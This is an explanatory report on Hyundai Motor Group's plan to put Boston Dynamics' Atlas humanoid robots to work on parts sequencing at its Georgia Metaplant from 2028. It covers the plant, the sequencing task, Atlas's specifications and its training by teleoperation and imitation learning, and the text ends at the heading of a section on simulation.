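# Hyundai Motor Group's plan to put Atlas humanoid robots to work at its Georgia Metaplant from 2028

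## What Hyundai announced, and the companies and factory involved

On 5 January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean group that makes Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars, announced that it would put humanoid robots to work in its factories from 2028. It made the announcement at CES, the annual consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. The robot, Atlas, is made by the Group's American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The first factory to receive it will be Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, a new car plant near Savannah, Georgia, usually called the Metaplant.

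Atlas will start on parts sequencing, which means picking parts and arranging them in the order the assembly line will need them. By 2030 the Group wants the robots to assemble components as well. Over time, according to Hyundai Motor Group (2026), they will also take on jobs with repetitive motions and heavy loads, and the Group will spread them across entire production sites as it validates their performance "process-by-process". Under that approach, success at sequencing would not by itself qualify Atlas for assembly. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group ushers in era of AI robotics* (2026) adds that the Group plans to supply the robots to other important plants around the world after the Metaplant.

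Boston Dynamics used the same event to unveil the version of Atlas that it intends to sell, but the robot that performed live on stage was the earlier prototype, which the Group describes as a research model. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it would begin making the product version at its Boston headquarters immediately, and that it had already committed all of its 2026 deployments. Those robots would go to the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), a new training centre that the Group was preparing in Georgia, and to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which is working with Boston Dynamics on the AI models that will control Atlas. Other customers would have to wait until early 2027.

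### The Group and Boston Dynamics

Hyundai Motor Group's companies make cars and also work in steel, construction, logistics, finance and information technology. The group says it employs about 250,000 people worldwide. Its best-known member is Hyundai Motor Company, which owns about 35 percent of Kia. Together, the two were the world's third-largest carmaker in March 2025, according to Fidelity's *Kia to produce hybrid cars at Hyundai's Georgia factory from next year*.

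Journalists often use "Hyundai" for both the Group and Hyundai Motor Company, which can confuse readers because the Group's companies have different roles in the robot plan. Hyundai Motor Company and Kia contribute factories, knowledge of how to control production, and data from their assembly lines. Hyundai Mobis, which makes car components, will supply the actuators, which combine a motor, gearing and electronics to move a robot's joints. Hyundai Glovis handles logistics. The distinction also matters for labour relations, because the union that went on strike in South Korea in 2026 was Hyundai Motor Company's. The union then reached the tentative August settlement reported in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

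Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* lists several other carmakers that were already trying humanoids when the Group made its announcement. Mercedes-Benz had bought a stake in the robotics firm Apptronik and was testing its robots in a couple of German factories. BMW had been testing robots from another firm, Figure AI, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Tesla was developing its own humanoid, Optimus. Of these companies, only Tesla, like Hyundai, controls both the car factories and the maker of the robot. Hyundai's ownership gives Boston Dynamics a place to train Atlas and a first large customer. But because the Group owns the robot's maker, its enthusiasm for Atlas is weaker evidence of the robot's usefulness than an order from an unrelated company would be.

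Boston Dynamics has built robots for more than 30 years. Two of its machines were on the market before Atlas:

- Spot is a four-legged robot that walks around industrial sites to inspect equipment and collect data, and it operates in more than 40 countries.
- Stretch is a warehouse robot that moves boxes, and it has unloaded more than 20 million of them since its launch in 2023.

Atlas was a research project for most of its history. Boston Dynamics says its commercial ambitions for the robot began some years before the 2026 unveiling. The company has experience selling robots for inspection rounds and unloading boxes, and keeping them working for customers, but neither job involves much of the varied handling that car parts require.

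Hyundai Motor Group was Boston Dynamics' majority shareholder in January 2026. In July, it said it would buy the remaining 9.65 percent from the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). It had full ownership by 17 November (Byun, 2026, *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics*).

### The Metaplant

The Metaplant is in Ellabell, in Bryan County, about 20 miles outside Savannah. It shares a site of nearly 3,000 acres with a battery factory and several suppliers. Its first car, a Hyundai Ioniq 5, left the assembly line on 3 October 2024, according to Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, which runs the plant. The plant formally opened on 26 March 2025.

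The factory at first made only electric cars. It added a second electric model, the three-row Ioniq 9, in March 2025, and a hybrid, the Kia Sportage, in the spring of 2026. Van Brimmer (2026), in *At the Hyundai Metaplant, manufacturing grows to three models — and counting*, reports that the Sportage shares one of the plant's two assembly lines with both Ioniq models, while the other line makes only the Ioniq 5. The Group eventually wants to build ten or more models there. This variety is relevant to Atlas's first job because, on a line that mixes models, a person or machine has to sort the parts so that the right ones arrive for each car in turn.

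Hyundai has not published production figures for the plant, so its output is uncertain. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) cites a South Korean news report, based on a confidential source, that put output at 65,000 cars in 2025. If that is right, the plant ran at just over a fifth of its initial capacity of 300,000 cars a year in its first full year.

The planned capacity has risen several times. At the opening ceremony, the Group's executive chairman, Euisun Chung, said it would grow from 300,000 to 500,000 cars a year (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026, the plant's chief manufacturing officer, Chris Susock, gave a long-range target of 580,000, expected in 2028. Two months later, José Muñoz, chief executive of Hyundai Motor Company, said he was considering 700,000 to 800,000 by 2028. *Hyundai weighs expanding Georgia factory, which could top Tesla for capacity* (Hansen, 2026) cites a company spokesperson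 as saying that no decision was final, and still gives 500,000 as the current target.

Atlas would arrive during a large expansion of the plant. In June 2026 the plant was running one shift. A second was due to start in September, and Hyundai plans a third, with production around the clock, by 2028. Hiring for the second shift alone was expected to take the assembly plant past 2,000 workers by the end of 2026. Because the robots would arrive while the plant is expanding, outsiders may find it hard to tell from its output or headcount what difference they have made.

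The Metaplant already uses many robots. *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (Hansen, 2026) describes automated sleds that carry metal parts and car bodies between stations, arms that lift and bolt on doors, and Spot robots that look for defects. Brent Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, told Hansen that most general assembly plants might have 30 robots and that the Metaplant has more than 300. General assembly is the stage at which a painted body receives its seats, wiring, trim and other parts. Stubbs also said 500 people work among those machines. Some supervise the robots from tablets. Others do tasks the machines don't, such as working seat belts into position and making sure buttons snap into place.

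### Why a robot of human shape

A typical industrial robot is a single arm that stands in one spot and repeats a programmed movement. It is fast and exact, but engineers have to bring the work to it in the same position every time. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with two legs, two arms and two hands, and can walk to the work.

Humanoid robots interest carmakers because the aisles, shelves, bins and trolleys in their existing factories suit people of ordinary height with two hands. To automate a manual job with conventional machinery, a company often has to rebuild the workstation around the machine, and perhaps again when the next car model arrives. A human-sized robot could in principle stand where the worker stood, reach into the same racks, and move to a different job when production changes. The Group makes a similar argument when it describes Atlas as "built to integrate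 with existing facilities".

A humanoid shape may not always be worth having. A machine on two legs has to keep its balance, and a hand with fingers is much more complicated than a clamp or a suction pad. If a job stays the same for years, a fixed arm or a wheeled vehicle can probably do it more simply. Stretch, which moves boxes all day, has wheels and one arm. The case for a humanoid therefore depends on whether enough jobs are too varied or changeable for ordinary automation but regular enough for a robot to learn.

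The Metaplant is in one respect an odd place to test that case, because its designers planned for heavy automation from the start. Its assembly shop is nearly twice as automated as those of the Group's existing factories. Conventional robots presumably already do much of the work that suits them, which leaves Atlas the tasks that people still do. The argument that humanoid robots suit buildings designed for people applies more strongly to the Group's older plants. But a new robot should be easier to connect at a plant that already runs on shared production data, so success in Georgia would not automatically carry over to an older factory.

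The Group presents these plans as "physical AI", meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Unlike a chatbot, which takes in text and returns text, a physical AI system uses input from cameras and other sensors to decide what to do, then moves something, such as a robot's arm or a car's steering. The Group applies the term to robots, smart factories and autonomous driving. The phrase was popular throughout the 2026 show, not only in Hyundai's presentation.

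The Group also uses the term for a business strategy. It wants to collect data from its manufacturing, logistics and sales, use the data to train AI, and put the improved AI back into its products and factories, where it will produce more data. A large carmaker has an unusual amount of factory activity to record. But beyond describing the training centre, the Group did not address in January whether a robot can learn to handle parts from such records.

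### What the Group committed itself to

On 5 January, the Group named the Metaplant as one of the sites in a global network that will receive Atlas. A separate sentence in the same announcement gave 2028 as the start for "processes with proven safety and quality benefits, such as parts sequencing". Ten days later, in its summary of the show, the Group said explicitly that deployment would begin with sequencing at the Metaplant. Axios and other outlets combined these details and reported a 2028 start in Georgia, and the Group has kept to that reading since.

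The Group's wording on timing varies. In the 5 January text, Atlas is described as starting work "Beginning in 2028", but the passage about the training centre has the Group deploying the robots on sequencing "By 2028". The wording in the later summary is "starting in 2028". Read strictly, "by 2028" means Atlas must be at work when the year opens, while the other two phrases would allow a first robot as late as December. The looser reading is safer because it appears twice in the Group's own texts and matches later news coverage. *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site Newsway, reported at the end of October that Atlas is to begin work in earnest at the American plant in 2028 and take on component assembly by 2030.

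The Group did not say how many robots would work at the Metaplant in 2028 or what Atlas would cost, both of which an outsider would need to know to judge the plan. The target of 30,000 robots a year is a production capacity. The figure of about 25,000 Atlas robots, which the Group made public in May, covers Hyundai and Kia production lines worldwide "over the next few years", according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The Group promised customers a good return and offered a subscription instead of an outright purchase, but gave no figure for either.

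The Group also set no performance threshold. The phrase "proven safety and quality benefits" implies that Atlas must pass some test before it joins the line, but the Group did not say how fast the robot must work, how many errors it may make, how long it must run without help, or who will judge the proof. A handful of robots sorting parts in one corner of the Metaplant in late 2028 would fulfil the plan as announced, as would several hundred, though the consequences for the factory and Boston Dynamics would be very different.

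Preparations are on schedule so far. The Group promised to open the training centre in 2026. According to Lee, it began pilot operations in June and full operation on 22 September, and the Group plans to expand it roughly tenfold in 2027. The table lists the main dates, and those from 2027 onward are still plans.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The Group announces the plan at CES, and Boston Dynamics unveils the product version of Atlas |
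| May 2026 | The Group announces a plan to use about 25,000 Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | The Group says it will buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics |
| September 2026 | The training centre begins full operation |
| November 2026 | The Group has full ownership of Boston Dynamics |
| 2027 | Expansion of the training centre; Atlas goes to additional customers |
| 2028 | Atlas starts parts sequencing at the Metaplant; capacity to build 30,000 robots a year |
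| 2029 | No step for Atlas in the January announcement |
| 2030 | Atlas moves into component assembly |

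## The factory work planned for Atlas and the robot built to do it

Parts sequencing, Atlas's first job, spares assembly workers from choosing between versions of a part by moving that choice to a separate area, before the car arrives. On the Metaplant's mixed line, for example, even two Ioniq 5s in a row may need different roof rails. If every version sat beside the line, the worker fitting the rails would have to choose the right one as each car moved past.

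### How parts sequencing works

The order of the cars is set before the racks are filled. *Mixed-model Sequencing with Reinsertion of Failed Vehicles* (2023), a mathematical study of how to schedule assembly lines, assumes that cars go through final assembly in the order they leave the paint shop. If one car comes out, the cars behind it close the gap. Some factories may have room to reorder the cars, but the order has to hold for at least as long as it takes to fill a rack and send it to the line.

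Factory software turns the sequence of cars into a list of parts. A manufacturing execution system tracks each car and what it needs, while a warehouse management system records where the parts are. Boston Dynamics' fleet software, Orbit, can connect Atlas to both. In an early demonstration with engine covers, Boston Dynamics gave the robot a simpler list of which bins to take parts from and which to put them in, and the robot generated its own movements.

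Suppliers deliver the parts in containers that each hold a single version. In *Getting Real with Humanoids*, Zachary Jackowski, who was then in charge of Atlas at Boston Dynamics, describes how a person re-sorts them onto a dolly, a small rack on wheels. For each slot on the dolly, the person or robot has to:

1. read the next line of the list and go to the container that holds the right version;
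2. find a part in the container and pick it up;
3. check that it is the right version, for instance by scanning a barcode;
4. carry it to the dolly and place it in the slot for that car.

The full dolly goes to the side of the assembly line, where installers take parts off it as the cars arrive. AllAboutLean's *Just in Sequence Part 3* explains that if anyone disturbs the order of the parts between the picking area and the line, someone has to pick them again.

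A person can do most of this without much thought, but a robot needs a separate ability for nearly every step. Boston Dynamics' *Making Atlas See the World* lists some of the difficulties. Many car parts are shiny or dark, which makes them hard to pick out with cameras. A part placed a couple of centimetres off may jam or fall. Some racks look identical, so Atlas tells them apart partly by where it expects each one to stand. Atlas also needs to recover from its own failures, for example by finding a dropped part on the floor and picking it up.

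The Metaplant relies heavily on kitting, which means gathering the parts for a particular car or task before they reach the worker. Jerald Roach, who heads general assembly there, describes an "aggressive kitting strategy" in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America*. He says it lets the plant handle more models and leaves workers with fewer decisions to make. But kitting takes labour that adds nothing directly to the car. *Bilevel Optimization for Just-in-Time Robotic Kitting and Delivery* (2022), a robotics paper, says kitting also has higher error rates on mixed-model lines. A carmaker that builds many models therefore has good reason to automate this work.

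Accounts of Atlas's first job differ slightly. The Group calls it parts sequencing. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that Atlas will start in January 2028 by unloading and sorting incoming parts, concentrating on boxes of large or heavy components. In September 2026, according to Lee, the training centre was preparing Atlas both to get materials ready for logistics and to sort parts into assembly order. Moving a heavy box mainly takes strength, while sequencing requires picking individual parts accurately. If Atlas spends 2028 mostly moving boxes, its work will be closer to what Boston Dynamics' Stretch already does in warehouses.

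In October 2025, a research model of Atlas sorted roof racks for the assembly line at a Hyundai factory in Georgia, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. This sequencing trial covered one kind of part, but Jackowski expects a complete sequencing system to handle thousands.

### What one misplaced part does

In this example, the next five cars on the mixed line need roof rails in four versions, A to D. The versions are invented, but AllAboutLean describes the errors. The table shows which rail each car would receive if the picker picked one wrong rail, if the picker skipped a line on the list, and if the factory removed a car after someone had filled the dolly.

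| Car | Rail it needs | Wrong rail picked for car 2 | Rail for car 2 skipped | Car 2 removed from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ioniq 5, standard trim | A | A | A | A |
| 2. Sportage | B | C (wrong) | C (wrong) | No car |
| 3. Ioniq 9 | C | C | D (wrong) | B (wrong) |
| 4. Ioniq 5, higher trim | D | D | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
| 5. Sportage | B | B | Car 6's rail (perhaps wrong) | D (wrong) |

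Picking one wrong part spoils one car. Skipping a part is worse, because every later part moves forward one slot and the errors continue until someone notices. If the slots are numbered and the picker leaves slot 2 empty instead of closing up the parts, an installer will see the gap and the later cars will still get the right rails.

In the last column, the dolly was correct when it left the picking area and became incorrect when one car was removed. According to AllAboutLean, removals for defects or repairs cause mismatches more often than picking mistakes do. So even a robot that never picked the wrong part would not prevent every mismatch. The factory's software would also have to report the removal in time for a person or machine to correct the dolly.

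Every remedy for a wrong part has drawbacks. A worker can swap it if the right one is nearby, but it often isn't. Taking the car off the line may mean stopping the line, which AllAboutLean estimates could leave hundreds of workers idle for ten minutes and cost more than the car is worth. Many carmakers therefore fit the wrong part and replace it later. Replacing a roof rail is a nuisance, but replacing a dashboard is much worse because workers may have to remove the seats and doors to reach it. Carmakers can also leave the part off and fit it later, but then anything that attaches to it has to wait too.

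### Why sequencing comes before assembly

Sequencing happens away from the moving line, so a robot has more slack. Full dollies can wait near the line as a reserve, so a short delay in picking need not stop any cars. If one robot is too slow, a second can share the work. The factory can also check a dolly before it leaves, when a mistake takes only a few seconds to fix.

The job is also unpleasant for people. Jackowski describes it as monotonous, with a lot of lifting, squatting and twisting, sometimes with heavy parts such as suspension struts. In a May 2026 presentation to investors, the Hyundai Motor Group companies gave similar reasons for starting in factories, which they said offer repeatable surroundings, repetitive tasks and a financial return that is easier to calculate than in a shop or a home.

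Boston Dynamics also chose sequencing because it is hard for conventional machines. Jackowski writes that Hyundai has sound reasons for not automating any job it still does by hand. In sequencing, containers and dollies come and go, and parts sit in dark compartments, some near the floor and others at the top of a rack. He argues that a robot that can handle these conditions will have many of the abilities it needs for other jobs. This is plausible for walking, finding things and gripping them, but less convincing for assembly, which adds several difficulties that sequencing mostly lacks.

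Cars at the Metaplant move through assembly on automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which are flat self-driving carriers. A robot fitting a part to a moving car would have to follow the car as well as control the part. Fitting parts also requires more accuracy than placing them in a dolly slot, which can be fairly roomy. A bolt has to line up with its thread and a plug with its socket, often within a millimetre or so.

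The parts may also bend. Roach told Hansen that hoses, wires, carpets and trim panels "don't necessarily always react the same way", and that handling them takes skills people have. A camera and a digital model of a rigid bracket can show where all of its edges are, but a bundle of wires lies differently each time and changes shape when someone pulls one end. To press a clip into place, a worker pushes until it gives and can usually feel whether it has caught. Roach said that "sense of feel is very hard to teach automation". Too little force leaves a rattle or a loose connection, and too much can break the clip.

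Assembly gives each worker a fixed time per car. Kia's older factory at West Point, also in Georgia, makes about 1,500 cars a day in three eight-hour shifts, according to McElroy (2026) in *Insights & Observations*. That is one car every 58 seconds, or a few seconds less allowing for meal breaks. A robot that needed 70 seconds for a job on such a line would hold up every car behind it. The Metaplant was running much more slowly when McElroy, a veteran car-industry journalist, visited in 2026, and its managers did not expect full line speed until 2028, the year Atlas is due to start work there.

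The Group's target for 2030 is "component assembly". 권 describes the aim as precision assembly, but the Group has not named the components, so it is unclear how difficult the work will be. If Atlas assembled modules from rigid parts at a stationary bench before they went to the line, it would not have to follow a moving car or handle parts that bend. Fitting a wiring harness inside a moving Ioniq 5 would be far harder. Both would probably count as component assembly, so meeting the 2030 target could mean a modest advance on sequencing or a very large one.

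The choice of task also affects how many robots the Group can use. According to its investor presentation, the Group plans to use more than 25,000 robots in its own operations for sequencing and assembly. The presentation does not give a separate figure for each.

### What the Metaplant already automates

According to *Can man and (dog) robot work together?* (Van Brimmer, 2026), the whole plant has hundreds of AGVs and more than 1,000 robots that weld, paint, move and inspect cars. More than 1,700 people worked there in May 2026. The roughly 300 robots in general assembly are more unusual than the total, because general assembly usually isn't heavily automated, while welding and painting are in most car factories.

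Several of the automated jobs involve large, rigid parts. Robots take the doors off each painted body so that people can work inside, then refit the doors near the end of assembly. McElroy had not seen robots do this anywhere else. At West Point, people do the same job with lifting equipment. RCR Wireless lists other automated steps at the Metaplant, including adjusting the gaps around doors, setting the headlamps and joining the body to the chassis. Machines also line up the battery and suspension beneath the car, and check that each fastening is present and tight enough.

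These jobs suit conventional robots because the plant controls where everything is. Roach told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that different models share the same reference points for their major components, so the equipment needs little change when a new model arrives. Cameras correct for the small differences that remain. The robots still depend on what is in front of them being roughly predictable, which in general assembly is often true of doors but seldom of carpets.

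Moving materials is largely automated as well. AGVs and electric tuggers carry metal panels to the welding area, and McElroy saw no forklifts on that route. Automated systems also unload trailers. During assembly, each car's carrier raises or lowers it to suit the worker. The AGVs make the layout flexible. The Metaplant took two weeks to add the hybrid Sportage to its lines, Hansen reports, while Kia took about ten months to add electric cars at West Point, which uses conveyors. The comparison is loose because the two projects differed in other ways, but reprogramming a route is clearly easier than rebuilding a conveyor.

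CleanTechnica's *A Look Inside Hyundai's Metaplant* (2026), written after a visit that Hyundai paid for, points out that the factory has to maintain, charge and direct every one of its automated guided vehicles (AGVs). Problems tend to occur at launch and again as the machines age. A fleet of humanoids would add to this work, and each robot would have many more moving parts than an AGV.

People do most of the remaining work. Trainees at the plant's training school practise installing steering wheels, air bags, wiring harnesses, brake lines and trim, and they spend a 40-hour week on a mock assembly line before starting in the factory. People also deal with problems. On his tour, McElroy watched a worker hammer at the rear opening of a Sportage body while technicians discussed another body nearby. Roach calls the heavy and repetitive jobs the "low-hanging fruit" of automation, and machines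 at the Metaplant already do many of them.

Sequencing is one of the jobs between those two groups. It is heavy and repetitive, which suits a machine, but the parts and their positions vary too much for a simple one. Machines can unload the trailer and carry the finished dolly to the line, so a robot that could sort the parts would fill a gap in a largely automated route.

### Whether a simpler machine could do the job

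Hyundai could also fill that gap without a humanoid. The cheapest option may be to keep the person and make mistakes less likely, for example with lights that mark the right bin and a scanner that rejects the wrong part. Suppliers could also deliver parts already in order, which should be easier because several of them share the Metaplant's site, but someone would still have to sort the parts in the supplier's building.

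A fixed robotic arm can sort parts if other equipment brings the containers to it. Such arms are fast and don't have to balance or carry a battery. *Bilevel Optimization for Just-in-Time Robotic Kitting and Delivery* presents a system in which a robot prepares all the kits and delivers them when a person needs them. It also cites earlier work in which a robot took over all the kitting and productivity rose well above that of a manual system. These results show that kitting does not require a humanoid, but not that one arm could handle the thousands of parts in a car factory, some of them heavy and awkward, without a lot of special equipment.

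Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) could bring the containers to the robot arm and take the dollies away. The Metaplant already has AGVs, but it would have to rearrange the picking area around the arm and might have to change the arm's grippers to handle new parts. Boston Dynamics says Atlas needs no such rebuilding.

Atlas's closest competitor is probably a robot with the same arms, hands and cameras on a wheeled base. It could move between containers and use much the same software. Wheels use less energy than legs, and a robot with a wide and heavy enough base won't fall over when the power fails. The Metaplant's floors should suit wheels, since hundreds of automated guided vehicles already drive over them. With a column to raise and lower them, the arms could reach both the bottom and the top of a rack.

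Legs have some advantages even on a flat floor. A legged robot can squat, lean and shift its feet to balance a heavy part, and it can stand close to a rack without a wide base getting in the way. It can also step over a cable or climb a few stairs, which matters more in older factories. Jackowski stresses range of motion in sequencing because parts may be near the ground or at the top of a container. But a jointed waist and a lifting column could provide much of that range without legs.

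A wheeled robot therefore looks like the better starting point for sequencing at the Metaplant alone, although nobody has published a direct comparison of cost or performance. Atlas's legs will be hard to justify if it stays in the picking area. But if it can move on to assembly and to other plants, the Group can spread the cost of developing it over many jobs, and Atlas may be worth having even if it isn't the best choice for any single one.

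The Group has also automated factory work with simpler machines. Its Singapore factory has automated about 68 percent of its logistics, according to *How Hyundai Motor redefines the factory floor with robots and AI*, a page from Singapore's economic development agency, EDB. The Group also makes mobile robots and collaborative arms, which can work near people, and it exhibited them with Stretch in a logistics display at CES. It could combine these machines to do some of the work it intends for Atlas. A fair test in 2028 would compare Atlas with such a combination as well as with a person.

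### What the specification means on a shift

The product version of Atlas is 1.9 metres tall, compared with 1.75 metres for the research model that sorted roof racks in 2025. Both weigh 90 kilograms. The ratings below come from Boston Dynamics' sales sheet for the product version, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026).

| Feature | Rating | Relevance to sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg | Has to fit the aisles and work near people |
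| Reach | 2.3 m | Helps with high shelves |
| Lifting capacity | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg with one hand | Limits which parts and boxes it can move |
| Battery life | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Sets the number of swaps |
| Battery swap and charging | 3 minutes to swap, 1.5 hours to charge | Affects working time and the number of spares |
| Joints | 56 degrees of freedom | Useful, but says little about skill |
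| Sensing | Touch sensors in fingers and palm, 360-degree cameras | Important for gripping, placing and spotting people |
| Identification | Barcode scanner and RFID | Important for checking parts |
| Sealing | IP67 | Little, unless the work area is wet or very dusty |
| Temperature | -20 to 40°C | Little inside the factory |

Battery swaps should take up little working time. In ordinary use, Atlas would need one swap during an eight-hour shift if it started with a full charge. Working around the clock, it would need about six a day, taking about 18 minutes in total. Heavy lifting would double this to about 12 swaps and 36 minutes, or 2.5 percent of the day. Walking to and from the charging station would add a little. Since a battery recharges in an hour and a half, a spare would be ready before the next swap even in heavy use.

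Atlas changes its own batteries, so no worker has to do it every few hours. A factory with many robots would still benefit from staggering the swaps, because robots that started a shift with full batteries and did the same work would otherwise queue for the chargers.

For sequencing, 30 kilograms is a more useful lifting figure than the 50 in the Group's announcement, because the work means lifting all day and Atlas can lift 50 kilograms only briefly. For example, a robot that lifted a 30-kilogram box once a minute for eight hours would move more than 14 tonnes. Few people could do that safely, so the heavier boxes are a sensible place to use Atlas. But the sheet does not give a separate limit for loads held at arm's length, which strain the joints most, so a part deep inside a container may be harder to lift than its weight suggests.

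The 2.3-metre reach is presumably how high Atlas can raise its hands. That is more than it would need at racks like those on West Point's assembly floor, which McElroy found were no higher than a person's chest. Reaching down may be the harder part of the job, because Atlas has to bend or squat to take parts from the bottom of a container, then stand up with the load while keeping its balance.

Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, a total that covers all the joints in its body, including several in the fingers. A hand needs only six to put an object in any position and at any angle within its reach. The extra joints let Atlas reach around an obstacle or keep its balance while its arms are busy, but they also give the software more to control. For sequencing, how far the joints can rotate may matter more than how many there are. The Robot Report explains that Atlas's joints have no wires across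 them to limit their rotation. In principle, the robot could take a part from a container, turn its upper body and put the part on a dolly behind it without turning its feet.

The hands have to handle a wide range of parts. Touch sensors can help when a hand blocks the cameras' view, because they may detect that a part is slipping or has caught on the edge of a slot. They matter even more for assembly, where the robot would need some substitute for the feel that Roach describes. The sales sheet lists sensors in the fingers and palms but doesn't state how small a force they can detect.

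Atlas uses its cameras to detect people, and it pauses when someone comes within a certain distance and waits for them to pass. This lets it work without a fence, but frequent pauses could slow its work in a busy aisle. Boston Dynamics says staff can replace a broken limb on site in under five minutes, so a repair need not keep the robot out of use for a whole shift.

The weather ratings have the least to do with the job. IP67 means that the robot keeps out dust and can survive briefly in shallow water. Staff can wash it down, which would be useful in a food factory but is not necessary for picking dry parts indoors. The plant also does not need a robot that works at -20°C. The upper limit of 40°C may matter a little more if Atlas works in an open loading area, where Savannah's summers could bring temperatures closer to that limit. These features make more sense given that Boston Dynamics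 hopes to sell Atlas to many industries.

The barcode scanner may prove more useful at the Metaplant than several of the headline figures. A scan can distinguish two versions of a part that look almost the same, before the wrong one reaches a car. RFID tags also identify parts, but by radio, which works without a clear view of a label. Both methods work only if the supplier has tagged or labelled the part correctly. The sales sheet doesn't list how many parts Atlas can handle per hour or how accurately it places them, which a manager planning a sequencing area would probably want to know first.

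## How Atlas is trained at the Georgia centre

Atlas has to learn how to handle particular car parts. Its engineers used to program such movements by hand, but Scott Kuindersma, Boston Dynamics' head of robotics research, says in The American Bazaar that they now rely more on teaching, demonstrations and machine learning. Most of the teaching for the Metaplant takes place at the training centre on the same site.

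### Inside the training centre

At the centre, Atlas practises on real car parts away from the running assembly line, so a dropped part doesn't delay production. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes the interior as shown in a documentary that Boston Dynamics released on 30 September, eight days after full operation began. Car bodies, shelves of parts and workbenches stand roughly as they would in a factory. Atlas bends at the waist, lifts a wheel and tyre with both arms, and carries parts away from a workbench. A second Atlas works around the same car while researchers stand beside the robots and watch monitors.

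Boston Dynamics made the film with Hyundai Motor Group and Bloomberg Media Studios, so it is better evidence of what the centre contains than of how well the robots perform. Viewers also can't easily tell from footage whether Atlas is acting on its own. WBUR (2026) reported, for example, that an engineer nearby piloted the robot by remote control during the January stage show in Las Vegas.

When the centre opened, its trainers were guiding Atlas by teleoperation, or remote control by people, according to a Boston Dynamics announcement covered in IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026) lists the teleoperated work as moving parts, sequencing them and putting away bulky components. The research model sorted roof racks autonomously in October 2025, so Atlas doesn't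 always need remote control. The teleoperation probably means that the centre was still mainly collecting examples for the product version to learn from.

Boston Dynamics runs that collection rather like a production line. In *Atlas Launches 'Two-Shift System'… To Be Deployed on Site Within Two Years*, Kim (2026) reported in August that the company was hiring supervisors for a second shift of its data team, from 2:30 to 11 p.m. The team monitors the quantity and quality of its data, why attempts fail, and yield, which presumably means the share of recordings good enough to use.

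Sources give different dates for the centre's expansion. In August, José Muñoz told investors that Hyundai would enlarge the site more than tenfold by the end of 2026, according to WardsAuto. In September, Boston Dynamics announced that the centre would move in 2027 to a new building on the same site, about ten times as large. The 2027 date is more reliable because it was announced more recently and comes from the company that trains the robots. More floor space would allow more mock workstations, but the amount of training will also depend on how many robots and operators the centre has.

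### How a demonstration becomes a skill

To teach Atlas a job, such as moving a suspension strut from a container to a slot on a dolly, a person first does it by controlling the robot. The operator sees the robot's surroundings through a virtual-reality headset and moves hand controllers, which Atlas's hands follow.

The Decoder reports that Boston Dynamics also records people wearing suits with motion sensors. This is quicker to set up because it doesn't require a robot. But a person's arms and hands differ from Atlas's, so software has to convert the movements. The recording also lacks the robot's own view and sense of touch. Teleoperation avoids both problems, but it is slower, and the operator may not feel what the robot's fingers are touching. That could matter a lot when the robot handles a plastic clip, though it matters little for a strut.

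During the demonstration, a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands many times a second. At 30 recordings a second, a 20-second demonstration gives 600 examples, each pairing what the robot sensed with what the operator made it do next. Staff then discard poor attempts and label the rest with a description of the task.

A model learns from these examples to predict the operator's action. This is imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, training searches for the model settings that give the smallest average error:

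$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_{\theta}(o_i,g_i),\,a_i\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $N$ is the number of recorded examples, and $i$ identifies one of them.
- $o_i$ is what the robot sensed at that moment, such as its camera images and joint positions.
- $g_i$ is the instruction, for example "put the strut in slot 3".
- $a_i$ is the action the operator chose.
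- $\pi_{\theta}$ is the model, usually called a policy, which predicts an action. $\theta$ stands for its adjustable settings, often hundreds of millions of numbers.
- $\ell$ measures the difference between the predicted action and the operator's.
- $\theta^{*}$ is the group of settings with the smallest average difference.

This simple version can go wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If half the operators grasp the strut from the left and half from the right, the average of their movements may send the hand into the middle of it. Newer models deal with this by learning the range of actions people take and choosing one. Consistent demonstrations still help. According to The Robot Report, Atlas can learn almost anything a person can "consistently demonstrate through teleoperation".

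Another weakness of copying is that a small error can put the robot in a position no operator demonstrated, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ rather than $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, a task twice as long could produce four times as many mistakes.

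The usual remedy is to let the robot try the task, see where it fails, and show it what to do from there. If Atlas knocks the strut over, an operator can take control and demonstrate how to pick it up. The team adds that recovery to the training data and retrains the model. The recording of the failure helps the team find the cause, but the model shouldn't learn to imitate it.

The Group describes a similar loop at the centre, in which staff feed data from both successes and failures back into the AI model, then return the improved robot to work (최, 2026, *'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화*).

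### Practice in simulation

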